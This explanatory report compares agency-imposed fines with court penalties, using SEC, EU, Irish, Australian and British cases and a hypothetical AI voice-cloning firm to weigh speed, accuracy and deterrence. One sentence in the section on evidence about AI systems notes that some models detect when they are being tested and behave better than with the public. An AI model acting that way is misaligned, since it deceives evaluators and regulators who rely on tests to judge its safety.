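|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | Jarkesy launches two funds, which raise about $24 million |
| 2011 | The SEC starts investigating |
| March 2013 | The SEC charges Jarkesy and his firm in-house |
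| 2014 | An administrative law judge decides against them |
| 2020 | The SEC's commissioners issue the final order, with a $300,000 penalty |
| May 2022 | A federal appeals court annuls the order |
| June 2024 | The Supreme Court upholds the appeals court, because fraud penalties require a jury |

The judge decided within two years of the charge, which is quick for a contested fraud case. The commissioners then took about six years to decide Jarkesy's internal appeal, longer than the two outside courts took combined. An American trial judge could well have finished in less time.

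Some of the delay came from an unusual event. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the SEC had appointed its judges unconstitutionally. The agency offered new hearings to people in Jarkesy's position, but he declined, according to Financial Advisor. Few defendants will have such a strong constitutional argument, but the SEC still changed its practice in response. Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Decision in SEC v. Jarkesy Limits the SEC’s Ability* notes that the agency has filed virtually all its contested cases in federal court since 2018.

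Courts can be just as slow. The SEC reported $17.9 billion in penalties and repayments for fiscal year 2025, and Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026) explains that most of it came from the final judgment in a Ponzi scheme case the agency had brought in 2009. Without that case, the total was $2.7 billion. A regulator choosing a route should not give either extreme much weight, but Jarkesy's case shows that an agency can lose its early speed advantage before any outside judge has reviewed the case.

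### Privacy cases

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most of Europe's big privacy cases against technology companies, because many have their European headquarters in Dublin. It investigates and decides these cases itself, but it has to show its draft decisions to the other European authorities, which can object.

The time Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes to issue a fine varies widely. It fined Twitter in December 2020, 23 months after opening the case, and Instagram in September 2022, after 24 months. WhatsApp's fine took 33 months. LinkedIn's, over its use of personal data for targeted advertising, took more than six years, from August 2018 to October 2024. The same agency handled all four cases under the same law, so the choice of route cannot explain the differences. The complexity of each case and the number of objections from other authorities are more likely reasons.

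The EU has responded by setting deadlines in a 2025 regulation on GDPR procedure, which applies from April 2027. The lead authority in a cross-border case will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or up to 27 months in the most complex cases. A simpler procedure has a 12-month limit. Even the 27-month limit would have greatly shortened the LinkedIn case. The new limits might have made little difference in the Twitter and Instagram cases, particularly because other authorities raise their objections after the draft.

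The SEC's experience gives some reason to expect deadlines to help. In 2003 it replaced its judges' non-binding goals with mandatory time limits because of concerns that the judges were not meeting the goals. Reviews by its commissioners, however, are still subject only to guidelines and remain slow.

Collecting a fine can also take a long time. A company does not have to pay an Irish privacy fine while its appeal is running, and if it does not appeal, the regulator still has to ask a court to confirm the fine. By the start of 2026 the regulator had collected roughly €20 million of the more than €4 billion it had imposed, and most of the rest was in litigation. Even a company with enough cash to pay immediately may not have to do so for many years.

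Australia's privacy regulator has had to go to court for large penalties, and its first success took longer than the Irish case against Twitter. Hackers attacked a business belonging to Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, in February 2022. The company reported the attack to the regulator in July, and the regulator sued in November 2023. In October 2025 iTnews reported a penalty of A$5.8 million, which Pulse+IT said was Australia's first civil penalty for a data breach.

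Both companies had reported a breach late, so they are reasonable to compare. Ireland took 23 months from Twitter's report to the fine. Australia took 39 months from the laboratory's report to the penalty, with 16 spent on the investigation and 23 in court. The agency route was clearly faster here, and the court's 23 months came on top of an investigation that Ireland would have needed as well. The laboratory admitted the breaches and agreed the amount with the regulator before the judge approved it, so the gap would presumably have been wider if it had contested the case to the end.

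The Australian case also shows how a penalty can affect detection time. Of the A$5.8 million, A$1.6 million was for assessing the breach too slowly and telling the regulator too late. Fines for late reporting probably speed up later cases more than a faster process for imposing fines would.

### Google in Europe and America

Competition cases are a hard test for any route because the authority usually has to prove how the conduct affected a market. Google has faced such cases through both agencies and courts.

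The European Commission opened its case on Google's shopping service in November 2010. Google was showing its own price-comparison results prominently in its search pages and pushing rival services down. The Commission spent much of the next four years negotiating promises with Google but never accepted them. It sent preliminary findings in 2015 and fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, six years and seven months after opening the case. Google lost its appeals in the EU's General Court in 2021 and in the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in September 2024. It covered the fine with a bank guarantee until that final ruling, and only then paid in cash.

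The Commission gave Google 90 days to end the infringement, under threat of daily penalties, and Google altered its shopping results in September 2017, seven years before the fine was final. Rivals complained that the changes were inadequate, but the changes gave them some remedy. Although the whole case took nearly 14 years, it shows that an agency's order to stop can take effect long before the appeals end.

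In the United States, the Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, after an investigation that began in 2019. A federal judge found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly and imposed remedies in September 2025. Google appealed in January 2026. The first ruling came about five years after the investigation began, less time than the European Commission took to reach a decision in its Google Shopping case.

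The comparison is not quite fair to the Commission, since the American case was mainly about the payments that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. The Commission's case on Android, Google's phone software, is a closer match because it covered payments to phone makers for installing only Google's search engine. The Commission opened that case in April 2015 and fined Google in July 2018, three years and three months later. That was almost two years faster than the American court on similar conduct, though a first appeal then took another four years. The American case also doesn't show how fast a court can punish, because the Justice Department asked the judge to change Google's conduct, not to fine the company.

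The Commission's newer cases on online platforms have moved faster. On 5 December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, two years after opening the case. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) lists the breaches: a blue tick that suggested X had verified an account when the user had only paid for the tick, a public database of advertisements that lacked important information, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. On the same day the Commission closed a similar complaint about TikTok's advertising database by accepting binding promises, without a fine.

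The Commission took less than a third as long to fine X as it took to fine Google over its shopping service. The rules seem to explain most of the difference. For X, an official could check whether a database contained the advertiser's name, but to fine Google the Commission had to define a market and show harm to competition. The two years it took to fine X cover only the easier part of that case. Harder questions, such as how X's recommendation system spreads illegal content, were still open at the time of the fine. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of those questions and opened another into X's chatbot, Grok.

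After the fine, X still had to propose corrections, and the Commission approved its plan only in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). That was 222 days after the fine and about two years and seven months after the case began.

| Case | First decision by | Case opened | First decision | Time between | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
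| Google Shopping | Agency | November 2010 | June 2017 | 6 years 7 months | 7 years 2 months |
| Google Android | Agency | April 2015 | July 2018 | 3 years 3 months | Over 4 years |
| Google search, US | Court | October 2020 | August 2024 | 3 years 10 months | Appeal filed January 2026 |
| X, blue ticks and advertising | Agency | December 2023 | December 2025 | 2 years | Appeal filed February 2026 |
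| LinkedIn, Ireland | Agency | August 2018 | October 2024 | 6 years 2 months | Not timed |
| Australian Clinical Labs | Court | November 2023 | October 2025 | 1 year 11 months | None, as the penalty was agreed |
| Jarkesy | Agency | March 2013 | 2014 | Under 2 years | About 10 years |

The dates for the two court cases start when the government sued, so they leave out the investigations, which added more than a year to each case. The agencies' dates mostly include the investigation. A list of prominent cases will also overstate how long both routes usually take, because companies settle routine cases or pay the penalty, and those cases get little coverage. With those corrections, the agencies look somewhat faster to a first decision on comparable facts, but times vary much more within each route than between them.

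### Small fines

Some regulators have made fining fast by keeping the fines small. Since 2022, France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, has had a simplified procedure in which a single member of its sanctions committee decides, normally on paper, and the fine cannot exceed €20,000. The CNIL does not publish the names of the organisations it fines this way. In 2024 it used the procedure for 69 of its 87 sanctions.

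Similarly, the shortest timetable in the SEC's in-house system, which allows 30 days for the judge's decision, is mainly for revoking the registration of companies that have failed to file their reports. The SEC describes these cases as more routine and notes that some go uncontested. They are quick because there is little to argue about, so a court with a simple enough procedure could probably handle them quickly too.

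Australia uses *infringement notices*. The regulator sends the company a notice for a set amount, which the company can pay, usually without admitting anything, to avoid being sued over that breach. If it does not pay, the regulator has to go to court. Much like the American telecoms regulator's penalties, the notice is not binding, so it is fast only if the company chooses to pay. In October 2023 Australia's online safety regulator gave X a notice for A$610,500 because X had not properly answered questions about how it dealt with child abuse material. X did not pay, and the regulator sued that December. X's own challenge to the demand for answers ended only in July 2025, when it lost its appeal.

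Small fines suit minor, provable failures, such as a missing privacy notice or a late report. If Tarn had failed to tell users its clips were artificial, a €20,000 fine within a few months might be enough to make it add a label. But if it was earning €500,000 a month from an app full of fraud, the same fine would be little more than a day's revenue.

A fast route also needs some control over which cases take it, because an agency might choose it for reasons other than speed. Zheng found that the SEC was more likely to handle politically connected defendants in-house, where monetary penalties were more than 60% lower than in court after allowing for the seriousness of the case. These are associations, and weaker evidence could also explain both the choice of route and the lower penalties. Grundfest (2016), in *Fair or Foul*, suggested that federal courts should review the SEC's choice of forum,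 partly to push the agency to modernise its own procedures. Such reviews would slow enforcement, because defendants could contest the choice of route before anyone had examined the breach.

### British consumer law before and after

British consumer law moved from the court route to the agency route in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) case against the ticket resale site viagogo gives an idea of how long the court route took. The CMA opened its investigation into resale sites in December 2016 and sued viagogo in August 2018. In November, with viagogo's agreement, the court ordered it to give clearer information about tickets and refunds. The process took 23 months, including three in court. Viagogo then took until about September 2019 to satisfy the CMA that it was complying, and it paid no fine.

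The CMA opened its first eight investigations under the new law in November 2025, including another into viagogo. One of the eight, into the Automobile Association's driving school, ended in a settlement that included the £4.2 million fine. That case took at most about a year, roughly half as long as the earlier viagogo case.

It is hard to credit the time saved to the removal of the court. The court took only three of the 23 months in viagogo's case, so skipping it would have left 20. The CMA may have moved faster because of two other changes. The new law bans hidden compulsory charges outright, and a breach of that ban is easier to prove than a misleading advertisement. A possible fine of 10% of turnover also makes a company keener to settle early. A court that could impose the same fine under the same rule might have saved much of the same time.

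No contested consumer fine has yet run its full course, so the total time one takes is also unknown. The Automobile Association settled, and Euro Car Parks' appeal is about an unanswered information request, so the High Court will not have to decide whether the company mistreated its customers.

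## Accuracy: wrongful fines, missed breaches and what win rates show

A regulator can nearly always decide faster by checking less, so comparing the speed of agency fines and court penalties means little without some idea of how often each route gets the answer wrong. Critics of agency fines mostly worry about *wrongful fines* on companies that broke no rule. The opposite error is a *missed breach*, which goes unpunished because the decision maker cleared the company or nobody brought the case.

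If Ofcom demanded near-certainty before it fined anyone, it would impose fewer wrongful fines but miss more breaches. Reducing both errors at the same time requires better evidence, which takes time and money to gather.

### What accuracy costs

In *Accuracy in Adjudication*, the Harvard legal economist Kaplow (1998) treats accuracy as something a legal system pays for, and argues that its benefits vary greatly from one setting to another. Suppose a regulator's draft decision against Tarn, the voice-cloning company, has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an outside laboratory could cut that chance to 6% by testing the app for £200,000. If a wrong decision would do £4 million of damage, the test is worth £160,000 (4% of £4 million), so the regulator should not buy it. If the decision would close the app and a mistake would cost £20 million, the test is worth £800,000, so the regulator should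 buy it.

The laboratory test also takes time. If it takes two months, and fraud through the app costs victims £2 million a month, they could lose £4 million during the delay. An interim order that stopped most of the fraud would prevent most of that loss. Regulators that can stop a harm early can therefore take more care over the fine.

Errors also affect companies that no regulator investigates. If a regulator fines 80% of the companies that break a rule and, by mistake, 10% of those that obey it, a £10 million fine means that a company expects to pay £8 million if it breaks the rule and £1 million if it obeys. Obeying then saves £7 million, instead of the £8 million it would save if there were no wrongful fines. Wrongful fines may also scare companies away from lawful products. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, weighs this chilling effect against deterrence and concludes that the right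 strength of evidence depends on factors almost entirely separate from the usual "more likely than not" test. On that reasoning, a regulator should need less proof against an app with few lawful uses than against a medical model on which many patients rely, though legislators rarely set the standard of proof that way.

### Investigators and judges with the same employer

A federal judge has no stake in the SEC's record. The SEC commissioners who vote to bring a case, by contrast, also hear any appeal from the agency's own administrative law judge. They review that judge's decision afresh and, as Grundfest notes, can raise the sanction as well as lower it.

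People who have approved a case may be reluctant to decide it was a mistake, and their agency may also gain from winning. *The SEC's Shift to Administrative Proceedings* (Choi and Pritchard, 2017) assumes that the SEC tries to maximise its number of cases, total penalties and good publicity, partly because it has to show Congress results when it asks for its budget. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, worried that specialist judges might develop a "narrow, tunnel vision view of the law".

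Defenders of agencies regard this narrowness as expertise. Andrew Ceresney, who ran SEC enforcement, counted specialised fact-finders among the advantages of its in-house proceedings. An official who reads accounts all year may recognise that an odd-looking transaction is routine, and clear a company that a jury would have punished. The same official may spot a trick that jurors would miss. Expertise can therefore reduce both kinds of error, while bias towards the agency makes wrongful fines more common and missed breaches rarer. An official can be both expert and biased, so evidence is needed to show which has more effect, and much of it comes from a dispute about the SEC.

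### The SEC's win rates

In May 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC had won 90% of contested cases before its own judges since October 2010, compared with 69% in federal court. Many outlets repeated the figures, including Government Executive in *The SEC's 'Home Court' Advantage* (2015). An update six months later put the rates at 86% and 70%, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

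The newspaper also reported that one in-house judge, Cameron Elliot, had ruled against all 28 defendants who contested their cases before him. A retired SEC judge, Lillian McEwen, alleged that the chief judge had questioned her loyalty because of her rulings (Compliance Week repeats both claims). The SEC's inspector general investigated the bias allegations and in January 2016 reported finding no evidence for them, according to the law firm Burr & Forman.

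Elliot's record is less striking than it sounds. If every in-house judge ruled for the SEC 90% of the time, each would have about a 5% chance of ruling for it against 28 defendants in a row. The SEC had five such judges, and if each had heard 28 defendants, the chance that at least one would always rule for the SEC would be about 24%. The true chance was probably higher, because the SEC often charges several people over the same facts and their cases tend to have the same outcome.

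The win rates had a large effect on policy. Half of the letters to the SEC about its 2016 procedural reforms cited them, and members of Congress introduced two bills that would have let defendants move their cases to court. Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased*, checked the figures by going through the enforcement actions the SEC filed in fiscal years 2007 to 2015, one defendant at a time. She left out people the SEC had sued only to recover money that others had passed to them, and follow-up cases that the SEC could hardly lose. That left 8,021 defendants, 5,832 in court and 2,189 in-house. About three-quarters of them settled. Like the newspapers, she counted a case as an SEC win if the agency proved at least one charge.

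| How the case ended | Court: cases | Court: SEC wins | In-house: cases | In-house: SEC wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial or in-house decision after a hearing | 127 | 105 (82.7%) | 156 | 139 (89.1%) |
| Summary judgment | 357 | 344 (96.4%) | 7 | 7 (100%) |
| Dismissal against the SEC's wishes | 29 | 0 | 0 | – |
| All of the above | 513 | 449 (87.5%) | 163 | 146 (89.6%) |
| The same, plus cases the SEC apparently dropped as unwinnable | 560 | 449 (80.2%) | 164 | 146 (89.0%) |

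A judge can grant *summary judgment*, a ruling without a trial, when the important facts are not in dispute. Most decided court cases ended that way, and the SEC won nearly all of them. Velikonja could get close to the newspaper's figures (67% and 90%) only by counting trials and dismissals in court and leaving out summary judgments. There is no good reason to omit them, since they settle the merits just as trials do. Including them makes the rates 87.5% and 89.6%, a gap that chance could easily explain.

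Some of those court wins were close to automatic. In 80 of the 344 summary judgments for the SEC, the defendant had already pleaded guilty or been convicted in a criminal case over the same conduct. Without those cases, the SEC's win rate in court falls to 85%, and the difference from its in-house rate is still not statistically significant.

The bottom row of the table is harder for Velikonja to dismiss. When she counted dropped cases as losses, the gap widened to almost nine points and became significant. She argues that this isn't evidence of bias among judges, because they never ruled on those cases. That seems right, but a defendant would still prefer a forum where the agency gives up on weak cases. The SEC may have dropped more cases in court because defendants there had better opportunities to expose the weaknesses before trial. But the evidence for this gap is fragile, because the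 effect was no longer significant in a fuller analysis that left out about 20 dropped cases with no recorded explanation.

That fuller analysis controlled for the type of case, whether the defendant was a firm or a person, and any criminal proceedings. Among decided cases, the SEC's odds of winning were 1.25 times as high in-house as in court, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its odds were more than five times as high against firms as against individuals. The charge also mattered a good deal. The SEC lost more than 40% of contested insider trading cases, almost all of which it brought in court.

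The SEC won 53 of 60 cases against stockbroking firms in-house and 23 of 24 in court. Against investment advisers, it won 47 of 52 in-house and 54 of 57 in court. In-house judges ruled against the SEC slightly more often than courts did in the industries they knew best. The pattern reversed in cases about misleading company reports, with the SEC winning 14 of 18 in-house and 35 of 51 in court. All of these case counts are small.

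Velikonja did not find bias, but her result does not rule it out. Her published figures imply that the odds ratio for an SEC win in-house versus in court could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.6. If courts rule for the SEC 87.5% of the time, in-house judges might rule for it in anything from 80% to 95% of similar cases. Later work points the same way. Velikonja reports in *What is Lucia About* that the forum made a significant difference in only 3 of 33 statistical models, when chance alone would produce one or two. David Zaring, another law professor, told the Supreme Court that defendants fared no better in court (*Amicus Brief of David Zaring*, 2018).

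### Which cases go where

Win rates can mislead even when everyone counts the cases correctly, because the SEC chooses where to bring each one. Suppose a strong case has a 95% chance of success and a weak one has a 50% chance, whether an in-house judge or a court hears it. If 80% of the in-house cases are strong, the SEC wins 86% of them (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%). If only 30% of the court cases are strong, it wins 63.5% of those. The different mix of cases alone produces a gap of 22.5 percentage points, slightly wider than the one the newspaper reported.

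Differences in the mix of cases can also hide a bias. Suppose in-house judges and courts both rule for the SEC in 95% of strong cases, but in-house judges do so in 70% of weak cases and courts in only 50%. If 40% of in-house cases and two-thirds of court cases are strong, the SEC wins 80% of its cases in both places. A reader who saw only those win rates would conclude that the judges were equally fair.

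It is unclear whether the SEC chose easier or weaker cases to bring in-house. Velikonja's data suggest that the in-house cases were easier, because many rules for stockbrokers and advisers do not require proof of intent. But Choi and Pritchard found signs that weaker cases moved in-house after 2010, when Congress let the SEC fine almost anyone without going to court. They compared actions from before and after 2010, using more than 300 that the SEC started between 2005 and 2015 against listed companies outside the financial sector. The SEC brought 27 such actions in court and 9 in-house in 2010, compared with 4 in court and 16 in-house in 2015.

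No one can observe the strength of a case directly, so Choi and Pritchard used indirect measures. Among in-house cases, the share with ordinary accounting charges fell from 60% to 40%, and the share in which the company had to accept an independent compliance consultant fell from 16% to 4%. In court cases, that second share rose from 6% to 13%. Other American regulators also penalised the company in 34% of the later court cases, compared with 10% of the later in-house ones. The average in-house penalty rose from nothing to $5.2 million, and the SEC credited companies with cooperating or fixing their problems in 74% of in-house cases, up from 58%. Choi and Pritchard conclude that the new power gave the SEC more leverage in settlements and that the SEC was bringing more marginal cases in-house.

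The evidence of leverage is more convincing than the evidence of weak cases. A company that has already repaired its controls has less need of a consultant, so the rise in cooperation could explain the fall in consultants. The SEC and the company had also settled most of these cases by the time the SEC filed them, so the sample barely overlaps with Velikonja's contested cases. Still, if the contested cases were weaker too, equal win rates would suggest that defendants were at a disadvantage, because weaker cases should lose more often. Velikonja acknowledges this possibility and doubts that win rates can settle whether the process is fair.

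An agency's leverage in settlement talks also affects accuracy. The SEC reportedly threatened people with in-house proceedings if they did not settle. A company that gives in to such a threat may pay a wrongful fine that win rates do not count.

Even two forums with identical cases and win rates could differ a lot in accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 companies that contest a fine broke the law. A careful forum fines 89 of those and one innocent company. A careless forum fines 81 guilty companies and nine innocent ones. The regulator wins 90% of cases in both, but counting wrongful fines and missed breaches, the careful forum makes 2 mistakes and the careless one makes 18.

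An agency could remove the selection effect by randomly assigning comparable contested cases to court or an in-house hearing. The SEC is unlikely to supply such data now because it has taken almost all its contested cases to court since 2018. Morgan and Zaccaro (2025), in *Staff Gone Rogue*, treat a contested in-house hearing as newsworthy in itself.

### When the SEC's internal wall failed

When one agency both prosecutes and judges cases, American law tries to limit the danger by separating its staff. Those who investigate or prosecute a case may not advise on its outcome. In April 2022, the SEC disclosed in its *Commission Statement Relating to Certain Administrative Adjudications* that its computer systems had not enforced this rule. Enforcement staff had access to databases holding confidential memoranda in which another group of lawyers advised the commissioners on how to decide appeals.

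The SEC (2023) published the findings of an internal review a year later. Enforcement's administrative staff had collected the advisers' memoranda along with their own division's papers. They opened memoranda about 28 pending cases and, in 20 of those, uploaded at least one to a database that all enforcement staff could read. Another 61 pending cases were affected only by memoranda on general procedure. In the case of George Jarkesy, the hedge fund manager who spent more than a decade fighting his fine, staff opened nine memoranda and uploaded seven.

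The review team interviewed more than 250 people and examined over 500,000 pages of emails and attachments. It found no evidence that anyone prosecuting the affected cases had read a memorandum about one of them before the commissioners voted, or that the access had influenced any decision. This is only partly reassuring, because the investigators were mostly SEC employees, with help from an outside consultancy, and they worked under the general counsel, whose own office had written the memoranda. A lawyer who was then suing the SEC, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation, compared the failure to a criminal prosecutor having secret access to internal advice memos.

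On 2 June 2023 the SEC dismissed its proceedings against 42 people and firms. Cosgrove (2023) quotes the order, which called the dismissals "a matter of discretion" and did not settle whether anyone had broken the law. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Mix-Up Leads It to Drop Cases Tied to KPMG Cheating, Cochran* (2023) adds that a separate order lifted bans on working in the industry in at least 46 other cases. Critics had feared that the SEC's failure would lead to wrongful fines, but it probably also led to missed breaches, since all 42 are unlikely to have been innocent. The same accident could hardly happen in a court, because its files are kept outside the prosecutor's systems.

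### Do internal safeguards work?

European agencies rely heavily on separate decision panels. At the CNIL, France's privacy regulator, the chair decides whether to open sanction proceedings and appoints a rapporteur, who proposes the fine but has no vote on it. A six-member committee that excludes the chair makes the decision. Some of the pressure for such panels came from the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against France in 2009 because its banking regulator had not clearly separated accusing a firm from judging it.

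Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sends contested fines to its Regulatory Decisions Committee, whose members, apart from the chair, are not FCA employees. The committee became more independent partly because of a 2005 case, in which a tribunal cut a fine on the insurer Legal & General from £1.1 million to £575,000 after finding that the FCA's predecessor had proved less mis-selling than it alleged. The regulator then reviewed its process, gave the committee its own lawyers, and required enforcement staff to show companies what they told the committee. In 2021 the FCA gave up some of this protection to act faster, moving several kinds of decision, such as cancelling a firm's permission to trade, from the committee to its own staff. Contested fines stayed with the committee.

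It is hard to tell how much such panels improve accuracy. The number of cases they reject is a poor guide, for the same reason that win rates are. A strict panel may reject as few cases as a lenient one because investigators have learned to bring it only strong cases.

The right to see the investigators' evidence probably helps too, because it lets a company find documents that support its side. In the SEC's in-house proceedings, enforcement staff had to open their investigation file to the defendant, while a defendant in court had to request specific evidence. But investigators had already decided what to collect, and until 2016 defendants in-house could rarely question witnesses before the hearing. That year the SEC began allowing each side three such interviews, or five in a case with several defendants, with up to two more if the judge agreed.

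Independent experts can catch mistakes that lawyers on either side may overlook. After EU judges annulled three of its merger decisions in 2002, largely because of weak economic evidence, the European Commission appointed a chief economist and set up internal panels to criticise draft decisions. The chief economist works for the Commission, so is not fully independent. Outside experts avoid that problem, but they may depend on the industry for consultancy work. If the agency can withhold an expert report that weakens its case, the company may pay a fine that the report would have prevented.

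### Evidence about AI systems

Some AI cases will depend on tests of a model, which are easy to misread. Suppose the law requires Tarn's filter to block at least 95% of attempts to clone a voice without permission. The regulator makes 200 attempts and six succeed. That 3% failure rate is below the 5% limit, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%. If the regulator makes 2,000 attempts and 60 succeed, the range narrows to between 2.3% and 3.8%, which is entirely within the limit. The extra attempts cost very little, so a regulator has no good reason to fine or clear a company based on the smaller test.

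Statistics cannot correct for badly chosen test attempts. Fraudsters may use tricks that the testers never thought of, and Tarn may complain that the testers used tricks no real customer would. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on different runs. Small changes in wording, in the developer's hidden instructions or in the surrounding filters can alter the result, so two competent laboratories may disagree. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better than they would with the public. A clean test is therefore weak evidence that a company complied, but a failure that others can reproduce is good evidence that something is wrong. Regulators who rely on tests alone will probably miss breaches more often than they punish innocent companies.

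The model may also change while the case is running. A developer that updates its product every few weeks may have replaced the harmful version before the regulator opens a case, and the fastest contested decisions in securities and competition law took about two years. If the developer runs the model only on its own computers, nobody else has a copy of the old version. The regulator's first letter should therefore order the company to keep that version, along with its filters, hidden instructions and usage records. Keeping them is much easier than reconstructing a deleted model, and the evidence is as useful to an innocent company as to the regulator. Old versions of models that anyone can download are easier to obtain, since copies survive.

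A specialist has the greatest advantage in deciding whether a test was sound, but many breaches do not depend on a test. Any competent judge can use documents and witnesses to decide whether Tarn assessed the risk of fraud before launch or ignored warnings from its own engineers.

On those questions an agency can employ engineers, run the same test on Tarn and its rivals, and learn from each case. The European Commission, for example, can evaluate general-purpose models itself under the AI Act. But the people who designed the test work for the body that then decides whether it was sound. In court, Tarn's lawyers could cross-examine the testers before a judge with no loyalty to them, though the judge might then have to choose between two paid experts without understanding either. Judges can appoint their own expert, but American judges seldom do.

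Antitrust law offers a little evidence on whether expert agencies decide cases more accurately than courts. Joshua Wright and Angela Diveley compared rulings by the US Federal Trade Commission, an expert agency that decides some competition cases itself, with rulings by ordinary federal judges. Appeal courts reversed the commission more often. However, the sample was small, and the commission may have taken on harder cases. Companies that lose before it can also often choose which appeal court hears them, and will pick a friendly one. In an earlier study, Wright and Michael Baye found that parties were less likely to appeal against judges who had some basic training in economics. The first result casts doubt on the greater accuracy of expert agencies, but the second suggests technical knowledge helps a decision maker who is already independent.

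Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal is independent of the competition authority, and its panels can include economists and accountants as well as lawyers. A similar tribunal for AI would need engineers who understand current models and have not worked for the company in the case or its competitors, and there may not be many of them.

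## Deterrence: the fine a company expects to pay

Suppose Tarn, the voice-cloning company, can save €5 million by launching without checking whose voices its users upload. A manager who cares only about money will compare that saving with what the breach will probably cost. The standard economic theory of punishment starts from the same comparison. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. This assumption probably fits companies better than it fits burglars, since companies employ people to do this arithmetic.

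In the simplest version, the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment, *p*. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, trace to Jeremy Bentham the rule that the best fine equals the harm divided by *p*. If a breach does €6 million of harm and the regulator punishes 30% of such breaches, the fine should be €20 million. A company then expects to pay €6 million, so it commits the breach only if it would gain more than the harm it does.

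But courts annul some fines, companies leave others unpaid, and many fines take years to collect. A fuller formula allows for this:

expected penalty = *p* × *q* × *F* × *c* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

- *p* is the chance that the regulator detects the breach and brings a case.
- *q* is the chance that the fine survives review in court.
- *F* is the size of the fine.
- *c* is the share of the fine that the government collects.
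- *r* is the yearly return the company earns on money it has not yet paid.
- *t* is the number of years until it pays.

### A fast fine against a durable one

Suppose *F* is €15 million, *p* is 0.3, *c* is 1 and *r* is 10%. If an agency collects its fine after two years and 80% of its fines survive review, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.8 × €15 million ÷ 1.21, or €2.98 million. If a court penalty is collected after five years and 95% of such penalties survive, the expected penalty is €2.65 million. Under these assumptions, the agency route deters more as long as more than about 71% of its fines survive.

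That threshold depends heavily on how impatient the company is:

| Yearly return (*r*) | Agency fine | Court penalty | Survival rate the agency needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €3.27 million | €3.35 million | 82% |
| 10% | €2.98 million | €2.65 million | 71% |
| 25% | €2.30 million | €1.40 million | 49% |

A large, patient company with cheap credit might belong in the top row, where the court penalty deters slightly more. A start-up that has to raise money within a year, or an executive who expects to leave before the fine arrives, is closer to the bottom row. Speed therefore matters most for deterring companies and managers who give little weight to future penalties.

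Neither route deters Tarn in this example, because the €5 million it saves by breaking the rule is more than the fine it expects to pay under either. To deter Tarn, the agency would need to raise its fine to about €25 million or punish half of all such breaches instead of 30%. At a 10% return, the expected fines under the two routes differ by about €0.3 million, which is small compared with how far both fall short of €5 million.

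The example also assumes that Tarn pays the agency's fine before its appeal ends, and gets the money back with interest if it wins. Many legal systems do not work that way. If the appeal takes three years and Tarn keeps its money until then, the agency collects after five years, the same as the court, and loses the advantage of its speed. The expected penalty falls to €2.24 million, and the agency deters more only if at least 95% of its fines survive.

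An agency could still make up for this by bringing more cases. If deciding cases itself costs less than suing, it might punish 36% of breaches instead of 30%, just enough to match the court penalty even if companies don't pay until the appeal ends. This is a better argument for agency fines than speed, but it holds only if the legislature lets the agency spend the savings on more investigations.

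### Whether certainty, speed or size matters most

In the formula, a 10% rise in the chance of punishment has the same effect as a 10% rise in the fine. Investigators cost money and larger fines cost almost nothing, so a government could apparently save money by dismissing half its investigators and doubling its fines. Polinsky and Shavell credit this argument to Becker and give several reasons not to follow it all the way. A company cannot pay more than it owns. People who dislike risk suffer more from a small chance of a huge fine than from a larger chance of a modest one. And if every breach draws the maximum fine, a company that has already broken the rule has no reason to limit the damage.

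Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believed the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity, and added that none of the prominent theories explained it. Much of the later evidence supports this belief. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist who reviewed the research in 2013, concluded that the chance of being caught deters crime much more reliably than the length of the sentence.

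Most of that evidence is about street crime, and its finding that longer sentences add little deterrence is weak evidence that larger fines add little. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the first years in prison may be the worst, and that offenders who discount the future care little about a tenth year that is a decade away. But if a company has to pay €20 million instead of €10 million on the same day, the second €10 million costs it as much as the first.

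There is less evidence on how the speed of punishment affects deterrence. A programme in Hawaii jailed people on probation immediately, but briefly, whenever they broke the conditions, and a randomised trial found large falls in drug use and new arrests. A later trial with about 1,500 people in four other American states found no clear reduction in arrests. Both trials also changed how certain punishment was, so neither isolates the effect of speed. They did not test how a company responds to a fine that arrives in two years instead of five.

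Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied American pulp and paper mills subject to water pollution limits and found that one additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the mill that was fined, which suggests that companies pay attention to penalties against their competitors. Warnings without a fine had no detectable effect. But the mills had to measure and report their own discharges, so the regulator could spot most breaches. An AI regulator that rarely hears about breaches should expect a much weaker effect from each fine.

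A 2016 review of corporate crime research by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found little clear effect from any single measure, but a clearer effect when regulators combined several. This gives reason to doubt that changing only who sets the fine would greatly change companies' behaviour.

### Share prices

A fine can also cost a company customers, investors and cheap credit, and researchers use share prices to estimate these losses. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied penalties that British financial regulators imposed on listed companies, and estimated that the companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that American companies that had misstated their accounts suffered reputational losses of about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

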